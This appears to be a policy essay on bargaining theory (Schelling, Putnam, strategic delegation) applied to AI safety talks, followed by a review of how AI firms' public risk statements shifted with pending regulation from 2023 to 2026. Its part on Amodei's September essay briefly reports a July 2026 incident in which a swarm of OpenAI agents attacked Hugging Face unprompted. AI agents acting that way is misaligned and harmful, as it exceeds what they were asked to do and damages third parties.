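A negotiator can say that he shares the other side's fears about AI and still escape a safety burden by claiming that his legislature would never approve the deal. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explains why such a constraint can be an advantage. The other side gains nothing by pressing a negotiator who can't give way.

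One of Schelling's examples is a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. He can't prove this just by saying it, but he could make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he won't pay it, and the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

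The buyer has not lied, because the bet made his claim true. Schelling distinguishes this from deceiving the seller about a fact, such as the buyer's income. He saw a similar advantage for American diplomats when Congress has fixed their position by law and will not meet again in time to change it. Schelling had the idea as a student, and he recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he then saw it at work continually during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

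The tactic fails if the seller doesn't know about the bet. The seller might also find the third party and pay him a little to release the buyer. If the buyer and seller bind themselves at the same time, there may be no price that both can accept.

A negotiator may face a constraint he never wanted, one he created himself, or one that is weaker than he says. He misrepresents the facts if he exaggerates a constraint or claims that others imposed one he created.

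### What a legislature will accept

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one level and, at the other, with the legislators, officials and interest groups whose support is needed to put a deal into effect. Putnam defines the leader's win-set as the set of deals these people would approve. A large win-set makes agreement more likely, but a small one can help the leader get better terms. During the Panama Canal treaty negotiations, for example, the U.S. secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

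Suppose two countries must divide 10 units of safety work. Country A's legislature would accept a share of up to 7, and country B's would accept up to 6, so A must do at least 4. If they split the difference between 4 and 7, A does 5.5. If A convinces B that its legislature would accept no more than 5, the range shrinks to between 4 and 5, and A does only 4.5. But if B also exaggerates and claims a limit of 4, A would have to do at least 6, which is more than its own claimed limit of 5. The talks then fail, although both legislatures would have approved an equal split.

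Panama could read the two-thirds rule in the US Constitution, but it could only guess how many senators would reject a slightly more generous treaty. Because each side knows its own politics better, Putnam expects negotiators who are dividing a fixed gain to understate their win-sets, the range of deals they could get ratified at home. He quotes a British diplomat who said that complaining about constraints at home was "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". An entrenched dictatorship would find that complaint harder to make, since foreigners doubt that anyone at home could block a deal.

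A leader who exaggerates opposition at home also makes his own promises less credible. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to his partner, who has to spend 4 on it before the legislature votes. If the partner thinks the chance of approval is 90%, it expects to gain 5. If the leader's complaints lower that chance to 50%, the partner expects to gain only 1 and may demand a payment before going ahead. Putnam adds that the partner may even pretend to have such doubts to get the payment.

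The leader therefore wants others to believe that the present deal will pass and that a slightly worse one will not. In 1978, President Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn before an economic summit, and later spoke to the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, about his own political problems. Carter convinced Schmidt that the United States couldn't end its oil price controls at once but could by 1981.

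Schmidt publicly resisted American demands for more government spending until the end, but he privately favoured it and "let himself be pushed". His finance ministry, his coalition partners and the central bank did oppose the spending, and foreign pressure helped him overcome their opposition. According to Putnam, only Schmidt's closest advisers suspected that he favoured it, and most American officials missed it. A leader who wanted AI safety rules that his own party opposed might likewise complain about foreign demands while quietly welcoming them.

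### Appointing someone less worried

A country can also seek better terms through strategic delegation, which means appointing a negotiator whose preferences differ from its own. Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, modelled two nations negotiating over a public good such as lower carbon dioxide emissions. In each nation, a decision-maker, such as a decisive voter or a prime minister, appoints a negotiator. If the negotiator also controls policy when talks fail, the decision-maker gains by choosing someone who cares little about the public good. The other side knows that this negotiator would do little without a deal, so it offers more to get one.

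In another invented example, the citizens of each of two countries value each unit of safety effort at 7, whichever country makes it, and an effort of x costs the country that makes it x²/2. At that level, a little more effort costs x per unit, so a country acting alone stops at 7. Without talks, total effort is therefore 14, and each country's payoff is 7 × 14 − 7²/2, or 73.5. But each unit is worth 14 to the two countries together, so they would do best with an effort of 14 each, which would give each country a payoff of 7 × 28 − 14²/2, or 98.

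Now each country appoints a negotiator. The negotiators can make side payments, they split the gain from agreement equally, and each chooses their own country's effort if talks fail. Suppose country A appoints one who values a unit of safety at only 4, while B's negotiator shares its citizens' value of 7. They agree on an effort of 4 + 7 = 11 in each country, and B pays A 24.75 to make their gains equal. The table shows the citizens' payoffs, with A's first.

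| | B's negotiator values safety at 7 | B's negotiator values safety at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A's negotiator values safety at 7 | 98, 98 | 68.75, 118.25 |
| A's negotiator values safety at 4 | 118.25, 68.75 | 80, 80 |

A does better by sending the less worried negotiator, whichever one B sends, and the same is true for B. Each country therefore makes an effort of 8 and ends up with 80, although each would have had 98 if both had sent negotiators who shared their citizens' concern.

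The countries would settle on 4 even if they could appoint anyone. If the negotiators' values are m₁ and m₂, they agree on an effort of m₁ + m₂ in each country, and the first country receives a payment of ¾(m₂² − m₁²), or makes one if that figure is negative. Its citizens' payoff is

14(m₁ + m₂) − ½(m₁ + m₂)² + ¾(m₂² − m₁²),

which is highest when m₁ = (14 − m₂)/2.5. If m₂ is 4, the best choice of m₁ is also 4.

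Much of the damage comes from letting the negotiators decide what happens if talks fail. If citizens kept that decision, each country would appoint someone who valued safety at 5.25, and both would do much better.

| | Effort by each country | Payoff to each country |
|---|---|---|
| No talks | 7 | 73.5 |
| Negotiators decide if talks fail | 8 | 80 |
| Citizens decide if talks fail | 10.5 | 91.9 |
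| Best joint outcome | 14 | 98 |

Segendorff calls the second row's arrangement strong delegation and the third row's weak delegation. In his numerical example, strong delegation is worse than no talks. Two identical nations each devote 80% of their resources to the public good without talks, 86% under weak delegation and 75% under strong delegation. In a second essay, he lets each side choose how much power to give its negotiator, and both give full power. So countries may not choose the less harmful arrangement on their own.

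Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005), in *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting*, found a worse outcome. When pollution is fully global, voters in their model elect politicians who ignore the environment, and the resulting agreement achieves nothing. Voters can be better off if their governments cannot negotiate.

Buchholz and colleagues get that result by assuming that every unit of abatement costs the same, as Arvaniti and Habla (2020) point out in *The Political Economy of Negotiating International Carbon Markets*. If each further cut costs more than the last, as in the invented example, countries can appoint negotiators who still care somewhat about the problem, and talks reduce emissions. The first AI safety measures are probably also the cheapest, since testing a model costs much less than holding it back for a year, so the milder result seems a better guide for AI.

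Even then, a worried country may lose by negotiating. Suppose citizens of one country value a unit of safety at 9 and citizens of the other value it at 5. The first country appoints a negotiator who values it at 6.67, and the second appoints one who values it at 1.33. Effort is again 8 each, but the worried country pays the other 32 and ends up with 80, instead of the 85.5 it would have had without talks. Arvaniti and Habla find similar cases for carbon markets. They think agreements without payments between countries are often more promising, because the prospect of a payment leads countries to appoint even less concerned negotiators.

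Other models give different results. In *Does Strategic Voting Undermine the Success of an International Environmental Agreement?*, two countries that differ from each other negotiate without payments, and voters in one of them elect a government greener than the median voter. Sarah Spycher and Ralph Winkler study treaties whose members follow a fixed rule for cutting emissions. When appointees decide both whether to join and how much to emit, the countries can achieve the best outcome for the people who made the appointments. A fixed rule leaves less to negotiate, which may explain why strategic appointments do less harm under these treaties.

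Evidence that people choose negotiators this way is limited compared with the theory. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), volunteers played a game inspired by climate talks, in which representatives decided for their groups and faced re-election after each round. The volunteers tended to elect selfish players, which fits the theory, although, as the title suggests, selfish representatives can also force others to cooperate.

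Strategic delegation is hard to expose because the negotiator may be sincere. If he thinks the danger is slight, his private papers will match his speeches. Anyone trying to show strategic misrepresentation would need evidence about the person who appointed him.

### The Senate before Kyoto

On 25 July 1997, about four months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution. Its sponsors were Chuck Hagel and the same Robert Byrd whom Carter had sent to Bonn. The resolution said that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that set new limits for industrialised countries unless developing countries also accepted specific commitments for the same period. The resolution had no legal force, but 34 senators can block a treaty.

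President Clinton adopted a looser version of the first condition. In October he said the United States would accept binding obligations only if key developing countries took part in a meaningful way. He also proposed returning American emissions to their 1990 level by 2008 to 2012, while the European Union wanted industrialised countries to cut theirs to 15% below that level by 2010. At Kyoto the developing countries refused to accept limits. Vice-President Al Gore flew in and told the American delegation to be more flexible, and the delegation agreed to a limit 7% below 1990 emissions. The United States signed the protocol in 1998, but Clinton never submitted it to the Senate.

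The constraint was real. Senators had announced it before the talks, and the protocol plainly failed the condition on developing countries. If all 100 senators had voted on the protocol, approval would have required at least 62 of the 95 who had backed the resolution to accept a treaty that violated it.

But the vote of 95 to 0 probably exaggerated how firm the opposition was. Senators risked little by supporting a non-binding resolution, and its wording attracted supporters of climate action such as John Kerry as well as opponents of any treaty. Some who voted for it might have accepted a compromise with weaker commitments for developing countries, but Clinton never tested this with a vote.

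The Americans gained less from the constraint than Schelling's argument might suggest. Developing countries did not give way, and the American delegation accepted a stricter limit than it had proposed, though it secured emissions trading. Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a leader breaks a promise because he can't get it ratified. That label fits Kyoto only partly, because the delegation knew the Senate's conditions when it agreed to the protocol.

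### Claims that someone else prevents a slowdown

Negotiators over AI can claim to be constrained by a legislature, a sceptical official or market demands. Testing each claim would require different evidence.

| Claim | Signs that the constraint is real | Signs that the speaker chose it | Signs of exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Senate would reject an AI treaty | At least 34 senators oppose the actual text, even after changes | The president stirred up the opposition, or insisted on a treaty when another legal form would do | A private count shows enough votes |
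| An official will not accept stricter terms | The official has the authority to refuse | A more worried leader appointed him to get better terms | The leader routinely overrules him |
| Investors or competitors prevent a firm from slowing alone | Funding or customers leave after a delay | The firm signed contracts or made promises that penalise delay | Internal forecasts show that it could afford the delay |

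No president has yet asked the Senate to approve a treaty on catastrophic AI risk, so nobody can count the votes. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported in September that Congress was divided over AI regulation and had no firm plans for it. This is weak evidence about a treaty, because a senator who opposes rules that bind only American firms might support an agreement that also binds their foreign rivals. Byrd and Hagel demanded roughly that for climate.

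Past votes on arms control treaties suggest that a two-thirds majority in the Senate is difficult but possible to get. The Senate rejected a ban on nuclear tests in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, but in 2010 it approved the New START treaty with Russia by 71 to 26. Putnam notes that a negotiator can show what his legislature will refuse by submitting a trial agreement. A president could do this with a modest AI treaty, such as one on reporting incidents, but Senate approval would be little evidence of whether a limit on training could also pass.

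A president may also have ways around the Senate. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. If a president insists on a treaty and then complains that he can't get 67 votes, the constraint is partly his own choice. But he may have a good reason to want a treaty, because the next president can easily leave an executive agreement, as Donald Trump left the Paris Agreement. If a foreign government demands a treaty for that reason, the Senate is a real obstacle.

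A White House that claimed it could do nothing about dangerous models without Congress would be exaggerating. According to Garekar, the Trump administration banned two advanced Anthropic models for a couple of weeks in June 2026 because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export control law, since there was no law specifically on AI safety. A short ban on two models does not show that the administration could use the same law to enforce a lasting limit on the whole industry.

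Appointments are even harder to interpret. Sacks, who as Trump's AI adviser shaped much of the administration's policy, is openly hostile to calls for a coordinated slowdown. A foreign government that had to negotiate with him might well lower its demands. But strategic delegation requires a difference between the two men's views, and none is visible, since Trump also rejects a slowdown. Arvaniti and Habla similarly suggest that two of Trump's nominees for environmental posts, one of them a coal lobbyist, could be seen as signalling his own views on climate change. To show that the appointment of Sacks was strategic, we would need evidence that Trump was privately much more worried about AI than Sacks and chose him partly to get better terms.

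Britain made the opposite kind of appointment in June 2023, when it chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead its new AI taskforce. Two months earlier, in the Financial Times, he had called for a slower race towards what he described as "God-like AI". In the invented example, a country weakens its position by appointing someone so worried. But Hogarth's job was mainly to build up technical research, and the international summit Britain hosted that November did not divide up any substantial burdens. His appointment is better evidence that the government took the danger seriously than that it sought an advantage in talks.

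An AI firm that says competition constrains it may mean that it can't slow down alone, or that slowing down alone would do little good because rivals would carry on. Amodei said in September that voluntary action by one company would not be enough. Sacks replied that firms worried by their own unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This would be a good answer to the first claim, but it doesn't address the second.

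Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run by at least six weeks shows that a leading firm can slow down alone, at least briefly. If Anthropic keeps its customers and can still raise money, it will find it harder to claim that investors or competitors make a six-week delay impossible. It could still truthfully argue that a year's delay would be ruinous. Sacks argues that slowing down can be in a firm's own interest, since a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face heavy liability.

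Investors may constrain a firm more in practice than in law. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. This makes it harder to argue that they have a legal duty to maximise profit. But a firm that needs billions of dollars for its next model still depends on investors, who can refuse to fund it.

A firm can also create the pressure it later complains about. Suppose it promises investors rapid growth and signs contracts for computing power that it must pay for whether or not it trains a new model. Like the house buyer's bet, those contracts make a delay expensive, and other parties have to take the cost seriously. An auditor could read the contracts and check whether the firm had asked for exemptions for safety delays. If it had never asked, it would only be guessing that investors would refuse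 to wait.

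## How did AI firms' statements about risk change as regulation came closer?

Outsiders can't read an AI firm's contracts or internal forecasts, but they can compare its public statements over time. If a firm adjusts what it says about the danger to suit its interests, those statements should change when the rules it faces change. A firm that changes only which rule it prefers may have learned something about regulation, or may have become less willing to pay to comply. The table lists the main statements since 2023 alongside each firm's requests and the rules lawmakers were considering.

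| What the firm said in public | What it asked of lawmakers | Rule then pending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023: reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | A US agency to license the most capable models | No US bill near a vote; the EU's AI Act before the European Parliament |
| Anthropic, July 2023: AI may soon help many more people carry out biological attacks | Safety tests before release | No US bill near a vote |
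| OpenAI, August 2024: California's bill would slow innovation | Federal rules instead | California's SB 1047, on catastrophic harm from AI |
| Anthropic, August 2024: the amended bill probably does more good than harm | Less enforcement before harm occurs (obtained in part) | SB 1047 |
| Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz, 2024: the bill would hurt innovation | Rejection of the bill | SB 1047 |
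| Google, March 2025: policymakers have paid too much attention to risks | A federal law overriding state AI laws | President Trump's AI Action Plan |
| OpenAI, March to May 2025: the United States must stay ahead of China | Relief from state laws; no approval before release | The Action Plan; a proposed ban on state AI laws |
| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI may arrive by early 2027 | More government testing; tighter chip export controls | The Action Plan |
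| Anthropic, June 2026: the risks are "clearly here" | Mandatory tests and a government power to block models | Nothing as strict in Congress |
| Anthropic, September 2026: AI progress must slow down | Evaluators inside every lab; common limits on the pace | Talks in the Senate Commerce Committee |
| Google, Meta and Nvidia, September 2026: signed an accord on auditing with Trump | Nothing binding in the accord | The same talks |
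| Anthropic, 30 November 2026: the right choices can make the risks "very small" | A law with tests, evaluators and a 60 to 90 day wait | Several bills, with no consensus; Democrats due to take over Congress |
| OpenAI, 30 November 2026: AI far beyond human understanding may be beyond control | Shared standards, with no law named | The same bills |

### A licence that nobody was about to require

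On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that his worst fear was that the AI industry would cause "significant harm to the world". He proposed a federal agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke their licences. Two weeks later he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

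Congress had no licensing bill close to a vote, so Altman's request had little downside for OpenAI. The European Union, however, was working on the AI Act, and the draft placed the heaviest duties on high-risk systems. In September 2022, OpenAI had sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, a language model it had released in 2020, was not in itself a high-risk system. Time published the paper in June 2023. A few weeks earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the law, and two days later he said that it had no plans to leave.

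These positions can be reconciled, since GPT-3 was much weaker than the models Altman wanted the United States to license, and he told senators he wanted to spare smaller developers. But the US rule was only hypothetical when OpenAI welcomed it, and the company had already tried to narrow a real one in Brussels.

In testimony in July 2023, Amodei warned that within two to three years AI might fill in the missing steps for people who wanted to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He recommended that new models pass safety tests before release, and compared them to cars and aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill if badly designed.

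Other people in the industry denied the danger from the start. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, wrote in June 2023 that it was a category error to think AI would decide to kill humanity. He wanted companies to build AI as fast as they could. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears of an AI takeover ridiculous. Neither had to change what he said about the danger to oppose later bills.

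### California's bill

SB 1047 was the first American bill on catastrophic AI risk to come close to becoming law. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. California's attorney general could have sued developers over harms such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that AI safety was a matter for the federal government and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta opposed it too. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz were especially worried about its effect on open models, which anyone can download and alter, because their developers can't control what others do with them.

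In July 2024, Anthropic asked the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, to remove a planned state regulator and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Wiener made many of the changes. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day threaten millions of people but could not tell which tests or safeguards would matter, so it concluded that the law should require only transparency. He thought a fixed list of requirements could easily lead a firm to spend 95% of its compliance effort on measures that turned out to matter very little.

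This is a reasonable argument, and Anthropic had run into the problem with its own safety policy. But it applies more to a fixed checklist than to SB 1047, which would have let developers write their own safety plans. The essay also leaves out Amodei's recommendation in July 2023 that models pass tests before release. By 2024 Anthropic preferred a weaker rule, although it did not claim that the danger had shrunk.

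### An administration that wanted speed

In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety and ordered an AI Action Plan to strengthen American dominance. Companies submitted suggestions in March. Google wrote that AI policy had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks", and that this was starting to change under the new administration. OpenAI stressed competition with China and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would exempt companies from state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz also wanted federal law to override state laws, and argued for regulating harmful uses of AI instead of its development.

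Anthropic told the government that powerful AI could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. It asked for tighter export controls on chips and more federal capacity to test models for security risks. In a February statement on the Paris AI summit, it had already called on governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans. These proposals fell short of the mandatory tests of 2023, but Anthropic was still warning a government that did not want such warnings.

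The sharpest reversal came on 8 May 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be to adopt a European-style system of government approval before release, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". The licence he had proposed two years earlier would also have required approval in advance. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 on the grounds that it preferred federal rules to state ones, but that can't explain this change, because both exchanges were about federal rules. Altman could have said that he still wanted a licence for the most dangerous models and objected only to a broader system.

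Days later House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amodei campaigned against it, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Anthropic then supported SB 53, a weaker successor to SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 in September. It requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. According to Amodei's June essay, Anthropic also helped pass similar laws in New York and Illinois.

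In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who gave his own money rather than OpenAI's, were among the founding donors of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and opposed strict state regulation. Meta set up its own fund in California. Anthropic responded in February 2026 by giving $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Because donations cost money, they are better evidence than testimony of which rules the donors wanted. They are weaker evidence of how much danger the donors saw, since someone can fear AI and still dislike having different laws in different states.

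Meta began to acknowledge risk a little more but did not accept more regulation. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. The same month, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, though OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it. Nvidia had been fighting export controls since January. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, said in June that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and argued that developers could make AI safe by working in the open.

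### From transparency to limits on speed

In January 2026, Amodei published an essay warning about AI, which Kahn (2026) described in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. In a passage that Quartz quoted, Amodei wrote that it was "deeply unclear" whether society was mature enough for the power it was about to receive.

A month later Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it had promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. According to Semafor, the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer required a pause if Anthropic lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic withdrew this promise at about the time keeping it might have become expensive, but it did not claim to be less worried. Even a very worried firm might drop such a promise if it expected its rivals not to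 pause.

In June Amodei went much further than transparency, proposing that qualified third parties test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, as it can ground an aeroplane. He was now asking for the sort of intervention before harm that Anthropic had tried to limit in SB 1047. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the proposals as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

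Amodei's main reason was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how much damage AI could do to computer security. He added that biological risks "may soon follow". Nearly three years earlier, he had told senators to expect such risks within two to three years. He seems to have expected them too soon, though that doesn't prove he was insincere.

Amodei made another forecast in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei acknowledged that the damage was minimal, but feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He also wanted slower progress because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The idea of "pacing" was already circulating. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the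 US frontier* quotes an earlier open letter that asked governments to support the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

OpenAI's public statements changed too. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that on 14 September Altman warned that humans could lose control of the future to AI, or that one person or company could gain too much power. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month for safety and security work.

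OpenAI and Anthropic still wanted different things from Congress. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic was among those who feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. Later in September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI describes it as voluntary and focused mainly on measures such as internal and external auditors. Signing a voluntary accord does not show that the six companies agreed about the danger.

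### One delay, two announcements

Anthropic had already partly disclosed the delay that made headlines on 30 November. In the prospectus it published on 26 October, before selling its shares, it told investors that it had recently put off training a new model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points this out and infers that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

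Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed training mainly to gain time to protect its model weights (the files a thief would need to copy a model) and to improve alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay.

| Date | Firm | What it held back |
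|---|---|---|
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic | Start of pretraining for its next model, by at least six weeks |
| From November 2026 | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model for capability research, for 14 days |

Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos had probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. If so, Anthropic gave up more then than in the November delay, which did not stop it from selling new models. Tech Trenches notes that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. The 14-day wait also exempts safety research and is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to impose.

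Anthropic's prospectus gives a rare chance to compare what a firm told investors with what it told the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the prospectus as warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledging that people inside Anthropic share this concern. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, while its rival SpaceX used 38 pages in its own filing. However, long lists of risks are normal in these documents, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

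thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, came away with the opposite impression. He thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety so that it would look like a normal company. By his reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it could get AI to improve itself. A month later Amodei was asking Congress for speed limits on that very process. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic is afraid of both the technology and losing the race. But an investor who read only the prospectus would have had little idea of how much Anthropic's chief executive wanted to slow down.

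Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company had sold about $81 billion of them in the largest IPO ever, at a price that valued it at around $1.5 trillion (*Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering*, 2026). It was raising another $26 billion privately from companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026).

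Eleven days later Amodei repeated his call for slower progress, and promised that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely. He also wanted states to stay free to pass stricter laws than Congress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects that Amodei seemed to think a domestic slowdown might make the risks very small. Amodei had made coordination with other governments one of his three steps in September, but he gave it much less space in November. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

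In an essay published the same day, Altman and Brockman were firmer about the danger than about the remedy. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. They also wanted developers to prove they could still monitor their models before going beyond a first threshold. But according to Diario TI, they did not explain where that threshold should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that limits were "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

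### Which firms changed their account of the danger?

Anthropic mainly changed which rule it preferred, moving from tests before release in 2023 to transparency in 2024 and 2025, then back to mandatory tests in June 2026, and finally to limits on speed. Amodei's estimate of the danger changed much less, although his view of when it would arrive did change. In 2023 he put the chance that something would go catastrophically wrong at 10% to 25%, and in 2025 he said there was a one in four chance that things would go "really, really badly".

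OpenAI changed both its rule and its emphasis. Altman talked about extinction and licences in 2023, mostly about infrastructure and competition in 2025, and about loss of control in 2026. He did not renounce his earlier fears in 2025, so he might have been selective about what he emphasised. He might also have honestly become less worried as new models came out without causing a disaster. His 2026 position is weaker than his 2023 one, since the November 2026 essay does not mention a licence or any other legal requirement.

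Google is difficult to classify. Hassabis signed the extinction statement in 2023, and less than two years later the company complained that policymakers were paying too much attention to risk. This may simply reflect disagreement within Google. Its preference for light federal rules hardly changed. Meta acknowledged more danger than before but still resisted binding rules. Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia did not significantly change their account of the danger or the rules they preferred. In December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren still expected Nvidia's Huang to argue against meaningful regulation of his business.

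### Four possible explanations

New capabilities can explain much of what Amodei said in 2026. He wrote in September that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. This is a good reason to want a slowdown in 2026 but not in 2023. New capabilities don't explain why Anthropic wanted weaker enforcement in 2024 than in 2023, or why OpenAI turned against pre-release approval in 2025, since models had become more capable in both cases.

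The security incidents can't explain every change in the firms' statements, because Amodei asked for mandatory tests in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack explains his September call to slow down much better. It also better explains OpenAI's pause that month, since the agents involved were OpenAI's own. The leaders of Google, Meta and Nvidia knew about the attack but did not make comparable demands. Perhaps they thought it less serious, or had more to lose from such measures.

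Politics best explains OpenAI's changes in position. OpenAI proposed licensing in 2023, when senators of both parties were interested in it. In 2025 the government wanted to win a race with China, and OpenAI proposed ways to do so. By November 2026 voters had given Democrats control of Congress, which made safety legislation more likely, as The Business Times reported. A poll in September had found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But OpenAI paused its training before the election, at what it called "a real competitive cost", so it was not just responding to the result.

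Anthropic's requests followed the political climate less closely. In both March 2025 and June 2026, it asked for more than Washington would accept. By June 2026 it also had less goodwill to lose, since Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using its technology after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Its proposals became stricter again once a law looked more likely. We would expect the reverse from a firm that supports regulation only while regulation is remote, but a firm that wants to shape a law it can no longer avoid might also do this.

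The share sale is the weakest explanation. Amodei was warning about AI years before the sale, and Anthropic had already sold the shares when he published his November essay, so the essay could not have raised the price the company received. The share price rose more than 10% during trading that day, but it was recovering from a fall the week before, and Tech Trenches notes that funds had to buy the stock because it was joining a major index. The sale may matter more for what Anthropic does next. The company has promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing power, and it now has public shareholders who will want that capacity to earn money.

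## Are AI firms' warnings a bid for rules that burden their rivals?

On the *All-In* podcast in May 2025, David Sacks called widespread job losses and superintelligence beyond human control "legitimate things to worry about", but he thought Anthropic was hyping them far beyond the evidence and suspected an agenda. According to Freedom Bunker, by October he was calling this a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that threatened American start-ups. In August 2026 he attacked a plan for testing models before release as a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. When Amodei published his November essay, Sacks wrote that the regulatory capture "could not be more obvious" and that Anthropic's lobbyists were contradicting Amodei's words.

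His best argument is still the one about fixed costs, because it holds even if the danger is real and Amodei is sincere. Waiting for a test would also hurt Anthropic, so his complaint about queues may be a reason to reject the rule, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic would want it.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) accuses AI firms of distracting people from present harms. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that examines automated decision-making. Cigarette companies used to delay regulation by asking for more research into harm their products were already doing, whereas AI companies, he argues, talk about harm that has not happened yet. In 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act with discrimination and deepfakes in mind. By his account, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European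 Commission, repeated the industry's warning about extinction that September and praised American firms' voluntary rules seconds later. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the act.

Kayser-Bril also notes that executives including Elon Musk signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a moratorium on new language models, then ignored it. That is a fair point against Musk, who announced his own AI company four months later, but neither Altman nor Amodei signed the letter. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives had a secret plan. He thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

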